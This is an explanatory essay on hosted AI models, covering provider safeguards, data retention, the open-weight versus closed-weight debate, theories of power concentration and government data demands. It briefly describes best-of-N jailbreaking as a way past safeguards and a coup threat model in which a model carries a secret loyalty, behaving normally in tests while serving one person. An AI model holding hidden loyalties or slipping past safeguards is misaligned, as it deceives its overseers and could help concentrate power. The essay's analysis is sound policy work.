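# Access to AI through hosted models: who uses it, who controls it, and whether it disperses power

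## Hosted models, open weights and who holds what

Most people who use advanced AI reach it over the internet. They type a request into an app, or their software sends one, and a model in a data centre computes an answer and sends it back. A hosted model is one that people use this way, on computers they do not control. The provider is whoever sells or grants access to the model and keeps the user's account. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its rival Anthropic, both work like this.

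A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, at great expense, until the model does its job well. Inference is the use of the trained weights, and it is much cheaper. During inference, a language model calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is, given the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. These fragments, called tokens, are often short words or parts of longer ones, and providers usually charge by the token.

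Running a model takes far less than building one. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), a paper on language models as research tools, lists what an outsider needs: the complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into fragments, a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. Anyone who has these and suitable chips can run the model without the developer, the organisation that trained it. A developer that wants users to keep depending on it keeps the weights private, which makes the model closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, under a licence that may carry conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which must meet a stricter standard. That standard also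 covers things like training data and source code, and it requires real freedom to use, study, modify and share the model. Only some open-weight models meet it.

### The path of one request

Suppose a small translation agency has written a program that sends its clients' documents to a hosted model through an application programming interface (API). The API lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers.

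The agency first needs an account and a key, a secret string that its program attaches to every request. Anthropic's *API overview* explains that, for Claude, the key identifies the customer, and each response includes one code for the customer's organisation and another for the individual request. Anthropic places every organisation on a tier that caps its monthly spending and the requests and tokens it may send per minute, and it offers the service only in certain countries. Anthropic can reject a request at this point without reading its content.

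A safety classifier is an automated system, usually smaller than the main model, that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, and its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several running at once, each detecting one kind of harm. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers in the Claude apps check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and the app's memory of earlier conversations, so a passage in somebody else's document can trigger a block.

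The categories in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* include cyberattacks, biology and requests that "could help with the development of competing AI models", which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict, so safety is not the only motive behind them. Anthropic warns that harmless work can be blocked under any of the three. An API customer can arrange for a second Claude model to take over a blocked request, and the response then names the model that answered. In the apps, a less capable model takes over by default, with a notice.

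OpenAI's published procedure depends more on repeated high-risk requests. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by level of risk. An organisation that keeps reaching the high levels gets errors and a warning email, and if it continues, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI recommends that customers attach a code for each of their own users, so that it can block one person without blocking the rest. It cannot currently lift a block on an individual code. The blocked person may have no account with OpenAI, and so no direct relationship with it.

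If the document gets through, the model receives it after a system prompt, a block of instructions that end users do not normally see. The agency writes this prompt (translate into plain German, keep the headings), and the provider can add to it. When a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically insert further instructions to steer the answer. The provider then alters the request instead of passing or refusing it, and the customer has little chance of noticing. A switch to another model is labelled, but Anthropic's account of the inserted instructions mentions no such notice.

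The combined text then goes to the model, which runs on specialised chips. Developers often don't own these chips. Three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), and developers rent from them. In ordinary inference, the machine has to hold the text in readable form while it calculates, so whoever operates the machine has the technical means to read the text, even where a contract forbids it.

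The operator also chooses which weights to load. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that models behind an API can change without notice. Customers can protect themselves by requesting a snapshot, a dated, fixed version of the model, by name. OpenAI's documentation for one of its recent models, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents snapshots as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent. Snapshots do not last indefinitely. In *Clarification needed*, a customer on OpenAI's developer forum repeated a company notice that four GPT-5 snapshots, three from August 2025 and one from October, will shut down on 10 December 2026. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep a model past its shutdown date.

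Anthropic and OpenAI also filter the model's answers. Anthropic's filters can stop an answer partway through, and the customer is then supposed to discard the incomplete text. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a check that holds back an answer until the check is complete, after which the answer may still be withheld. OpenAI adds that a delay does not by itself mean it has found a violation.

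A log remains afterwards, and its contents depend on the model and the contract. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, resells Claude among other models. For two of the most capable versions, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all requests and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may review those that a classifier has flagged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Some customers qualify for zero data retention, a contractual promise that the provider stores nothing after processing. For certain risks, Anthropic also summarizes individual exchanges and studies the summaries to find patterns across an account that no single request would reveal. In severe cases, it closes the account.

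Finally, the provider bills the agency for input and output tokens, and it can also charge for requests that produced nothing. Anthropic charges for refusals in three categories (biology, competing models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning), even when the refusal arrives before any output, to make large-scale probing of its safeguards more expensive. A mistaken refusal can therefore delay the agency's work and add to its bill.

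### Weights, computers and accounts

A single company can be involved at every point on that path because it has the weights, runs the computers and holds the customer's account. Discussions of "access to AI" tend to treat these three roles as one, though different organisations can and do fill them. Four arrangements of these roles are common.

| Arrangement | Who has the weights | Who runs the computers | Who holds the account |
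|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model from its developer | The developer | The developer, often on rented machines | The developer |
| Closed model through a cloud company | The developer, and in some cases the cloud company | The cloud company or the developer | The cloud company |
| Open-weight model on a commercial host | Anyone who downloads them | The host | The host, or a reseller |
| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | Anyone who downloads them, including the user | The user | Nobody |

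In the simplest case, a customer buys access to a closed model directly from its developer. That one company can then see what users do, change the model, set the terms of use, and withdraw or ration access. According to research from MIT and Georgia Tech cited by Brookings, closed models, whether sold directly or resold, had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue.

When a cloud company resells a closed model, either the cloud company or the model's developer may run it. Anthropic lists five ways to get Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic operates three of them, and the cloud company operates the other two, including Amazon Bedrock. Amazon runs each Bedrock model inside accounts that the model's developer cannot enter, as AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states, so Anthropic does not see what Bedrock customers send.

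Anthropic still has a good deal of power over access to its models when Amazon resells them. It makes human review by Amazon a condition of access to Fable 5, and according to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer who has forbidden all storage gets an error instead of an answer. Anthropic also decides which customers may have an exemption. In June 2026 it asked Amazon to revoke every user's access to Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, citing a US government export-control directive. The models had been available for three days, the software news site InfoQ (2026) reported. AWS has since listed Fable 5 as available again. Reselling a model this way hides the traffic from the developer, but either company can still cut the customer off, and so can any government that can command one of them.

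An open-weight model on a commercial host is still a hosted model, because it runs on someone else's computer. For example, Amazon hosts gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. AWS exempts it from the storage of flagged traffic that applies to OpenAI's closed models. But requests still go through an AWS account to an AWS machine, and AWS may suspend access to any model if a customer breaks its terms or fails to answer its questions. A host can also alter the model by adding a filter or compressing the weights to save money. Compression can reduce performance, according to Solaiman and colleagues. Open weights do give customers alternatives, because the developer cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded. A second host can offer the same model, and a customer with enough hardware can run it themselves.

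The user holds everything only in that last case, self-hosting. Solaiman and colleagues credit local hosting with stable access to an unchanging version of the model and no external dependencies. Because nobody else runs the model, nobody can close the user's account or watch for misuse, and the user can strip out the safeguards that the developer built in. The user still depends on developers for the next model. Open weights lag the best closed models, by four to seven months in cyber capabilities on a UK government institute's estimate in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and the largest open models need expensive machines.

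Firms commonly rent a bare machine from a cloud company and load open weights onto it, an arrangement that falls between using a commercial host and running a model on their own hardware. The firm chooses the model, the version and the filters, but the cloud company can end the rental. Solaiman and colleagues count this arrangement as self-hosting. A stricter definition, limited to models on hardware that the user owns or controls, excludes it.

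### Finer gradations

Developers can do more than publish or withhold a model's weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels, from closed to open: fully closed systems, which outsiders may not know exist; gradual or staged release; hosted access through a simple interface; access through a cloud service or API, which may allow extras such as further training on the customer's own data; downloadable models; and fully open systems, which come with the training data and every other component.

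A model can move along this scale, sometimes against its developer's plan. In 2019 OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, to leave time for research on possible harms. In 2022 Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Developers can also limit downloads to people they approve, but they can't reliably stop those people from sharing the file.

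In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman and colleagues argue that a scale of release leaves out much of what matters. Release makes a component available, but access, as they define it, depends on whether people can use it. They divide access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill they require) and utility (for instance, whether the model handles the user's language). Their example of a costly open model is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone who accepted the licence could download but which needed at least eight data-centre chips to run. A closed model with a free chat window can reach far more people.

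The models that are easiest to use may be the ones over which users have the least control. People disagree about whether wide use of hosted models disperses power or leaves it with whoever holds the weights, the computers and the accounts. Some argue that AI will not concentrate power if everyone can use it to extend their own abilities. The translation agency can now take on work that once needed a large firm, and so can its competitors. Solaiman noted that avoiding concentration of power is among the most prominent arguments for giving people access. Others reply that users rent these abilities and that the owner can take them back. Solaiman's analysis gives this reply some support, because an organisation that limits who may use its system keeps making critical decisions that add to the concentration of power. Brookings extends the worry from users to builders, because whoever controls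 an API can steer what other firms make with it.

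## How to judge whether a way of distributing AI disperses power

Both sides of this disagreement may say they want to "democratise" AI, but they can mean quite different things by it. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) separated four meanings. Democratising use means making AI easier for many people to use. Democratising development means helping more people design and build it, as when over 1,000 volunteers built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising profits means spreading the money AI earns. Governments could do this through taxes, or AI firms could bind themselves to give away part of their profits in any year when those profits exceed, say, 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising governance means giving the people whom AI affects a say in how others build, use and share it.

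These aims can conflict. An AI tool for discovering drugs is useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers, but other people could use it to find new poisons. If the public had a say, it might well restrict the tool. More democratic governance would then make use less democratic, although patients could still get the drugs.

Widening access can also conflict with democratic governance. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended the release of Stable Diffusion's weights by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling such a powerful technology. Seger and colleagues point out that he did not address who should make a decision as consequential as the release. They give governance priority over wider use, development and profit-sharing, because these three aims are good only if they fit the interests and values of the people affected. They would prefer a plainer term, such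 as "broad accessibility", for availability alone.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) is harsher, arguing that "democratisation" usually means broad access for businesses, which lease the use of a system while its owner keeps control. Rehak thinks that medium-sized models which people can run themselves do not change this, because users still lack what they would need to create one. But this conflates building a model with running it. A firm that depends on a developer for its next model can still keep running the one it has downloaded.

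### Freedom to use AI and power over the rules

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) questions the assumption that spreading AI widely will spread power widely. It defends hosted access, with controls on use, as a protection against misuse, and gives two arguments in response to the charge that this centralises power in developers' hands.

One way to judge this uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between freedoms and powers. A person has a freedom to do something if they have no duty not to do it. A power is an ability to change what other people may or must do. Someone who downloads a model gains a freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how anyone else uses it. Open release therefore takes the power to set common rules away from the developer without giving it to users, and undermines attempts to set such rules collectively. Shevlane would rather keep access controlled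 and put the controls under wider authority. Governments or independent civil society bodies could set standards for who gets which capabilities, and developers would have to apply them, much as shops must refuse to sell alcohol to children.

Shevlane also expects many AI technologies to favour people who already have legal authority, data or money. When handcuffs become widely available, police officers benefit because the law permits them to use handcuffs in arrests, but other people do not gain the power to arrest. Similarly, an employee cannot simply decide to use an AI surveillance system on their boss.

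Hohfeld's scheme includes immunities as well as freedoms and powers, so the argument from Hohfeld is sound but incomplete. An immunity protects a person from someone else's power to change their position. Downloaded weights give a user something close to this in practice, because the developer cannot alter or recall the copy, though the licence may still bind the user in law. A translation agency with its own copy cannot set rules for other agencies, but it doesn't need that power to be safe from the developer.

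Power is dispersed when no one actor or small group can direct or stop many others' use of AI at its own discretion. Immunities from such control directly serve this aim. A public say over common rules is a separate good, and hosted access does not provide that either. As Shevlane accepts, an institution outside the company would have to provide it.

The handcuffs argument works for tools that are useful only to someone who already has authority over others, but it is much weaker for tools that supply something the user lacks. Seger and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may help people with little schooling, or a poor grasp of the language, to write a formal complaint. The organisation that receives the complaint probably already had people to write its letters. The same general-purpose model can be both kinds of tool, so its net effect is an empirical question, and neither paper measures it.

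Shevlane adds that controlled access could keep AI from governments that want it for repression. It could, but a provider that can refuse such a government can also refuse that government's opponents, perhaps on the government's orders.

### Why unused power matters

A provider may never abuse this discretion, but the republican tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the American party) holds that people subject to such discretion are unfree anyway. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies this idea to AI using the philosopher Philip Pettit's 1996 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes but could at any moment, so the slave will probably still act to please the master. Pettit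 calls the remedy antipower, a means for the weaker party to hold the stronger one to account.

Hamilton's own examples come from advertising and social media. In one, someone secretly shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because targeted advertisements might otherwise appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. The shopper has changed their behaviour before any advertisement has appeared. Similarly, a firm that depends on a hosted model might drop a product that would compete with its provider's, although nobody has told it to.

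Critics of Pettit's account include the philosopher Jonah Goldwater, who argues that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference, so the more familiar liberal idea of freedom, as the absence of interference, can explain them too. The dispute matters less for hosted models, because on either account the firm that drops its product out of fear has lost something. The hard case is a provider that has unchecked discretion but never uses it, and whose customers never change their behaviour because of it. Even this counts as a drawback in practice, because owners, managers and governments may change after customers have come to depend on the service.

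The words "to the extent that" in Pettit's definition also matter, because few companies can act with complete impunity. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 with limits on its use for advanced AI development, which it at first hid from users. After widespread outrage it disclosed the limits but kept them, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Public anger therefore restrained the company only partly, and only after people had found out about the limits.

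The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it was Anthropic's to make. Transformer reaches a similar view for a different reason. A company sincerely worried about safety and a company seeking power might impose the same limits, so outsiders cannot settle the matter by guessing at motives and should ask who gets to decide.

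### Exclusive access and secret loyalties

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the extreme danger, which is that a small group could use AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and others, any of whom might refuse. If AI could do their work, a small group would no longer need them. The head of a government or company might deploy AI systems that obey only that person. Someone with control over training might give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but served that person's interests. The model might then pass the loyalty on to later models it helped to build. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that far surpassed everyone else's in strategy, weapons design or hacking. The remedies they propose include auditing models for secret loyalties and sharing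 the strongest capabilities among several independent groups.

A widely used hosted model offers little protection against concentrated power if its developer keeps a much better one for itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", which it used heavily for coding and generating data and had no plans to release. Anthropic reported a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one earlier that year. It also told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. The reported improvement is some way short of the overwhelming advantage a coup would require.

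The gap could widen for good reasons, such as safety. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that some staff at both companies feared their unreleased models were too powerful ever to release. If a company withholds its models because of such fears but keeps using them itself, it gains exclusive access to them.

Open weights are only a partial answer because they lag behind the best closed models. A downloaded model could also have a secret loyalty, though many independent people can at least examine it.

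### What hosted access spreads

Hosted access still spreads skill and can spread income, both of which bear on power. Someone who lives far from a doctor, or can't afford one, can get medical advice from a model. Seger and colleagues expect some users to turn productivity gains into money, though they note that companies usually charge for the more powerful tools.

Customers also gain bargaining power when providers compete for them. In June 2026, Transformer reported that OpenAI was considering price cuts to win business customers from Anthropic. Such competition can restrain a provider without any law, as long as customers can switch.

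Some of these gains last after access ends. A tenant who recovers a deposit with a letter drafted by a hosted model keeps the money even if the provider closes the account the next day. If the translation agency has replaced most of its translators with a hosted model, it may earn more than before but be less able to survive if the provider cuts off its access. That dependence gives the provider power over the agency that it doesn't have over the tenant.

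### The test

The test applies separately to each of the provider's four powers: seeing what users do, changing the model, setting the terms of use, and withdrawing or rationing access. For each power, the questions are who holds it, what restrains the holder, whether the user would notice its use, and how hard it would be for the user to leave the provider.

The questions about holders, restraints and exit follow from Pettit's definition, which concerns who can interfere, with what impunity, and in which choices. The question about notice is there because the usual restraints depend on it, since customers cannot complain, sue or leave over something they don't know about. For the translation agency, which buys a closed model directly from its developer, the answers might be as follows.

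| Power | Who holds it | What restrains the holder | Would the agency notice? | What would exit cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing use | The developer, and possibly the owner of its rented machines | Privacy law and the contract | Probably not | The cost of moving, with no guarantee that old records disappear |
| Changing the model | The developer | A snapshot, until it shuts down | Only if the developer gives notice or the agency runs its own tests | Testing another model and rewriting the instructions |
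| Setting the terms | The developer | Law, competition and public criticism | Yes for published rules, perhaps not for hidden limits | Finding a provider whose terms suit the work |
| Withdrawing or rationing access | The developer, and any government that can command it | The contract and, in some cases, the courts | Almost at once | Lost work until a replacement is running |

A way of distributing AI fails to disperse a given power if one actor or a small group can use that power over many people, nothing effectively restrains its use, and those people cannot easily leave. The same arrangement may disperse one power but not another. For example, Anthropic cannot see requests made to Claude on Amazon Bedrock, but it can still have access withdrawn.

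### Counting the controllers

The number of people under one holder matters as well. A small host might have complete discretion over fifty customers and almost no influence on the use of AI in general. A rough measure of concentration is the effective number of controllers:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is the share of all use that one controller can direct or stop, written as a fraction. Competition authorities use the sum in brackets, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how concentrated a market is. If five controllers have equal shares, N is 5. Unequal shares lower N because squaring gives the largest shares more weight.

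If three firms hosted all AI use, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the squared shares would be 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. N would be 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6, so control would be a little more concentrated than it would be among three equal firms.

If one government can order all three firms to cut users off, its share of that power is 100%, and N is 1. Adding a fourth firm under the same government would leave N at 1.

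Suppose instead that a tenth of users start hosting models themselves, leaving the three firms in proportion to their size. The firms now have 45%, 27% and 18%. Each self-hosting user is a separate controller with a tiny share, which adds almost nothing to the sum of the squared shares. That sum falls to about 0.308, and N rises to about 3.2. If all of these users had left the largest firm, N would be about 3.4, and if they had all left the smallest, about 2.9. The government that commands the three firms now controls 90% of use, so N is about 1.2 when the three firms are counted as one controller, assuming that the government cannot also stop people from running their own copies.

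N needs to be calculated separately for each power. If the three firms all resold one developer's closed model on machines the developer could not access, N would be about 2.6 for the power to see requests. N would be 1 for the power to withdraw the model if the developer could make all three firms stop offering it. Averaging the two figures would hide the developer's power to withdraw the model from all three. N also depends on what the shares measure, because a firm with a small share of users may have a large share of revenue or serve most of the hospitals.

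The count cannot replace the four questions because it leaves out restraint and exit. Three firms get the same N whether strong laws bind them or they can do as they please, and whether customers can switch between them in an afternoon or would need a year to leave. An open-weight model that hardly anyone runs barely changes N, yet it may restrain every provider if customers could switch to it quickly. N can also overstate how dispersed power is when firms act together. If all three firms adopt the same rule, a user refused by one under that rule will be refused by the others, but N is still 2.6.

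A high N does not mean the public has any say over common rules, which was Shevlane's concern. Ten thousand people running their own models would make N very high, but it would not give any of them a say in what the others do. N also excludes models like Anthropic's Model 2, because the shares cover only models that people outside the developer can use.

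## Finding out what a provider can see

The translation agency probably wouldn't notice if its provider stored a copy of a client's contract, so it has to rely on the provider's documents, its own agreement with the provider and the few settings it can check. What a provider stores differs by product, model and even feature, so "do you store our data?" is too broad to be much use.

### What the provider records

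Live classifiers scan requests as they arrive, and a host may run its own classifiers as well as the developer's. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes classifiers that look for harmful text and images in requests to and answers from OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A provider can check a request this way without storing it, but can still keep the classifier's result, such as a score, after the text is gone.

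OpenAI normally keeps logs of all API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the logs may contain requests, answers and classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Some features also have to store data to work, so a conversation or file that a customer saves through the API generally remains stored until the customer deletes it.

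Anthropic's standard terms for API customers are similar. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, it deletes requests and answers within 30 days. But if a classifier flags a chat for breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven, so a mistaken flag could keep a client's document on file well beyond the usual 30 days. If a customer's employee clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic keeps the related data for five years.

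Who can read stored text is a separate matter. For its most capable models, Anthropic states that none of its staff can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Eligible customers can get their own access logs, which are worth requesting because a log that only the provider can read does little to hold the provider accountable.

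Providers can also study conversations in bulk. Clio, an early tool for this that Anthropic described in 2024, used Claude to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that analysts could study the groups without reading individual chats. This protects individual users fairly well, but the provider still learns what its customers are doing collectively, which could help it decide which of their products to compete with. If the contract permits, Anthropic may also anonymise an organisation's data for research or statistics and keep it for longer, so the agency should look for that clause before it signs.

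### What survives zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a provider promises to limit what it stores, but the model and classifiers still process every request. OpenAI and Anthropic offer it only to business customers they approve, and both make exceptions. Anthropic keeps the classifier results. It may also keep anything the law requires, and flagged requests and answers for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. OpenAI keeps any image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material so a person can review it. After written notice, it can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

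Customers can also accidentally use features that the zero-retention promise doesn't cover. Anthropic's batch service, which processes many requests together, stores them for 29 days, and its code execution tool can keep data for up to 30 days. Under its older zero-retention contracts, Anthropic generally doesn't block such features. If the agency sent a thousand documents through the batch service, Anthropic would keep them for about a month despite the contract. The promise also covers only the organisation for which Anthropic has switched it on, so a second organisation under the same account needs its own approval.

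### The 30-day rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to vetted organisations. Under a new Anthropic rule, Anthropic or the cloud company would store all requests to these models and all their answers for 30 days. The research firm Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated, and that customers could not opt out. They could keep their old terms only by staying on other models. Consumers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

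Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Spying and extortion campaigns can look harmless one request at a time. Reviewing requests together can also protect customers. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security findings, attackers had used stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across requests.

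Many business customers objected. Within two days Microsoft had reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reported that the restriction applied to model choices in internal versions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, and that staff could still use other Claude models. Meanwhile, Microsoft was offering Fable 5 to its cloud customers.

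Banks, hospitals and law firms had a harder problem, because privacy rules limit where they can store confidential material and who may see it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that businesses must notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts when an additional firm holds their data.

Anthropic predicted in its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. On 19 August, OpenAI instead announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns of misuse without giving OpenAI the text. OpenAI agreed that checking one request at a time was not enough, because someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote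 access in another. The two companies therefore disagreed mainly about whether the provider had to hold the records itself.

About two weeks later, Anthropic made concessions. Alongside Fable 5.1, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the records in storage they control, and it offered eligible customers zero retention until the new system was ready. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the original policy "a big unforced error".

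The headline of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change, though. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which has included Fable 5.2 since November, 30-day retention is still the default. The temporary exception requires approval and is meant for a customer's internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it.

Customers could push back because Anthropic had announced the rule and a rival offered an alternative. But the customers who helped design the new system included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. A small translation agency can apply for the same exception, but it has much less bargaining power.

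### Government demands for user data

Forrester also linked the 30-day rule to a White House executive order, and suggested that safety monitoring was now close to "potential government visibility". The order is weak evidence for this, since it concerns companies voluntarily sharing new models with the government, not customers' data. A better reason for concern is that the authorities can demand data a provider has stored.

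Under OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026), US authorities need a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain non-content data, such as a user's name, email address and payment details. They need a warrant or its equivalent to obtain content, meaning what the user typed or uploaded and what the model answered. An Irish subsidiary serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and Irish authorities need an order authorised by a judge. Other governments usually have to go through official channels between states.

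OpenAI may disclose data without a legal order in an emergency that risks death or serious injury. US authorities can also ask it to preserve an account's data for 90 days, extendable by another 90. OpenAI tells users before it discloses their data unless the law forbids notice or the case is exceptional.

The table gives the number of requests OpenAI received, with the number that led to disclosure in brackets where OpenAI has published it.

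| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 (18) | 8 (6) | 0 (0) |
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

OpenAI received 37 requests in total in the first half of 2024. *Trust & transparency* lists 794 for the first half of 2026, about 21 times as many. The total more than doubled between the last two periods in the table. In the first half of 2024, OpenAI disclosed data for 75% of content requests and 62% of non-content requests. By the second half of 2025, those shares had risen to 83% and 65%, but OpenAI disclosed data for only one emergency request in ten.

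These numbers are still tiny compared with the number of users. OpenAI's June 2025 court filing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) refers to "hundreds of millions of users". If that means at least 200 million, the 2026 figures are at most about four requests per million users in six months, and fewer than one content request per million. But one request can cover several accounts. In the second half of 2025, the 146 non-content requests that led to disclosure covered 307 accounts.

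Anthropic reports far fewer requests than OpenAI. It says it received none in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received 2 content requests and provided data for both, and 20 non-content requests and provided data for 7. It also received 7 requests to preserve data and no emergency requests. It disclosed data for 35% of non-content requests, about half OpenAI's rate in the same period, but 20 requests are too few to show that Anthropic resists more.

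The counts leave out some demands. US law requires companies to report national security requests separately and in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025, alongside 309 ordinary requests. Anthropic reported 0 to 99 for all of 2024. Anthropic's figures would also leave out any demand sent to Amazon for its logs of Claude traffic.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

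Private litigants can also demand user data, and OpenAI (2026) has a separate procedure for them. One lawsuit changed what OpenAI kept about almost all its users. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other news organisations, the court ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to "preserve and segregate all output log data", including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI asked the court to reconsider. The court refused because it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), by the law firm Duane Morris.

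According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order to keep user data covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers except those with zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the education version. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October, but it still had to store some of the data it had collected since April.

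For more than four months, deleting a chat removed it from the user's account but not from OpenAI's storage. OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days had always included an exception for legal requirements. The order did not affect API customers with zero retention because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

In the same lawsuit, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the news organisations 20 million anonymised chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI had offered to search for the relevant conversations and hand over only those. District Judge Sidney Stein later upheld the order and rejected an objection on privacy grounds, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

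### Reporting users to the police

Providers also pass on information without receiving a demand. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, about 160 for every government request it received. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it. OpenAI has largely set its own rules for reporting threats of violence, and a mass shooting in Canada has put those rules under scrutiny.

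In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Edelson, a law firm that now represents victims, quotes OpenAI's threshold in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI closed the account. In February 2026, according to the authorities, the user killed eight people, six of them at a school. OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting that the user had opened another account.

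OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. In September, 30 people who had been at the school sued, alleging that officials responsible for public relations had overruled the safety team. OpenAI denies the allegation (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

The case for reporting is that OpenAI's staff had seen a warning, some had taken it seriously, and closing the account did not stop the user. But Israel National News reported that local police already knew the attacker, had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A report might have made them act again, or it might have added little to what they knew.

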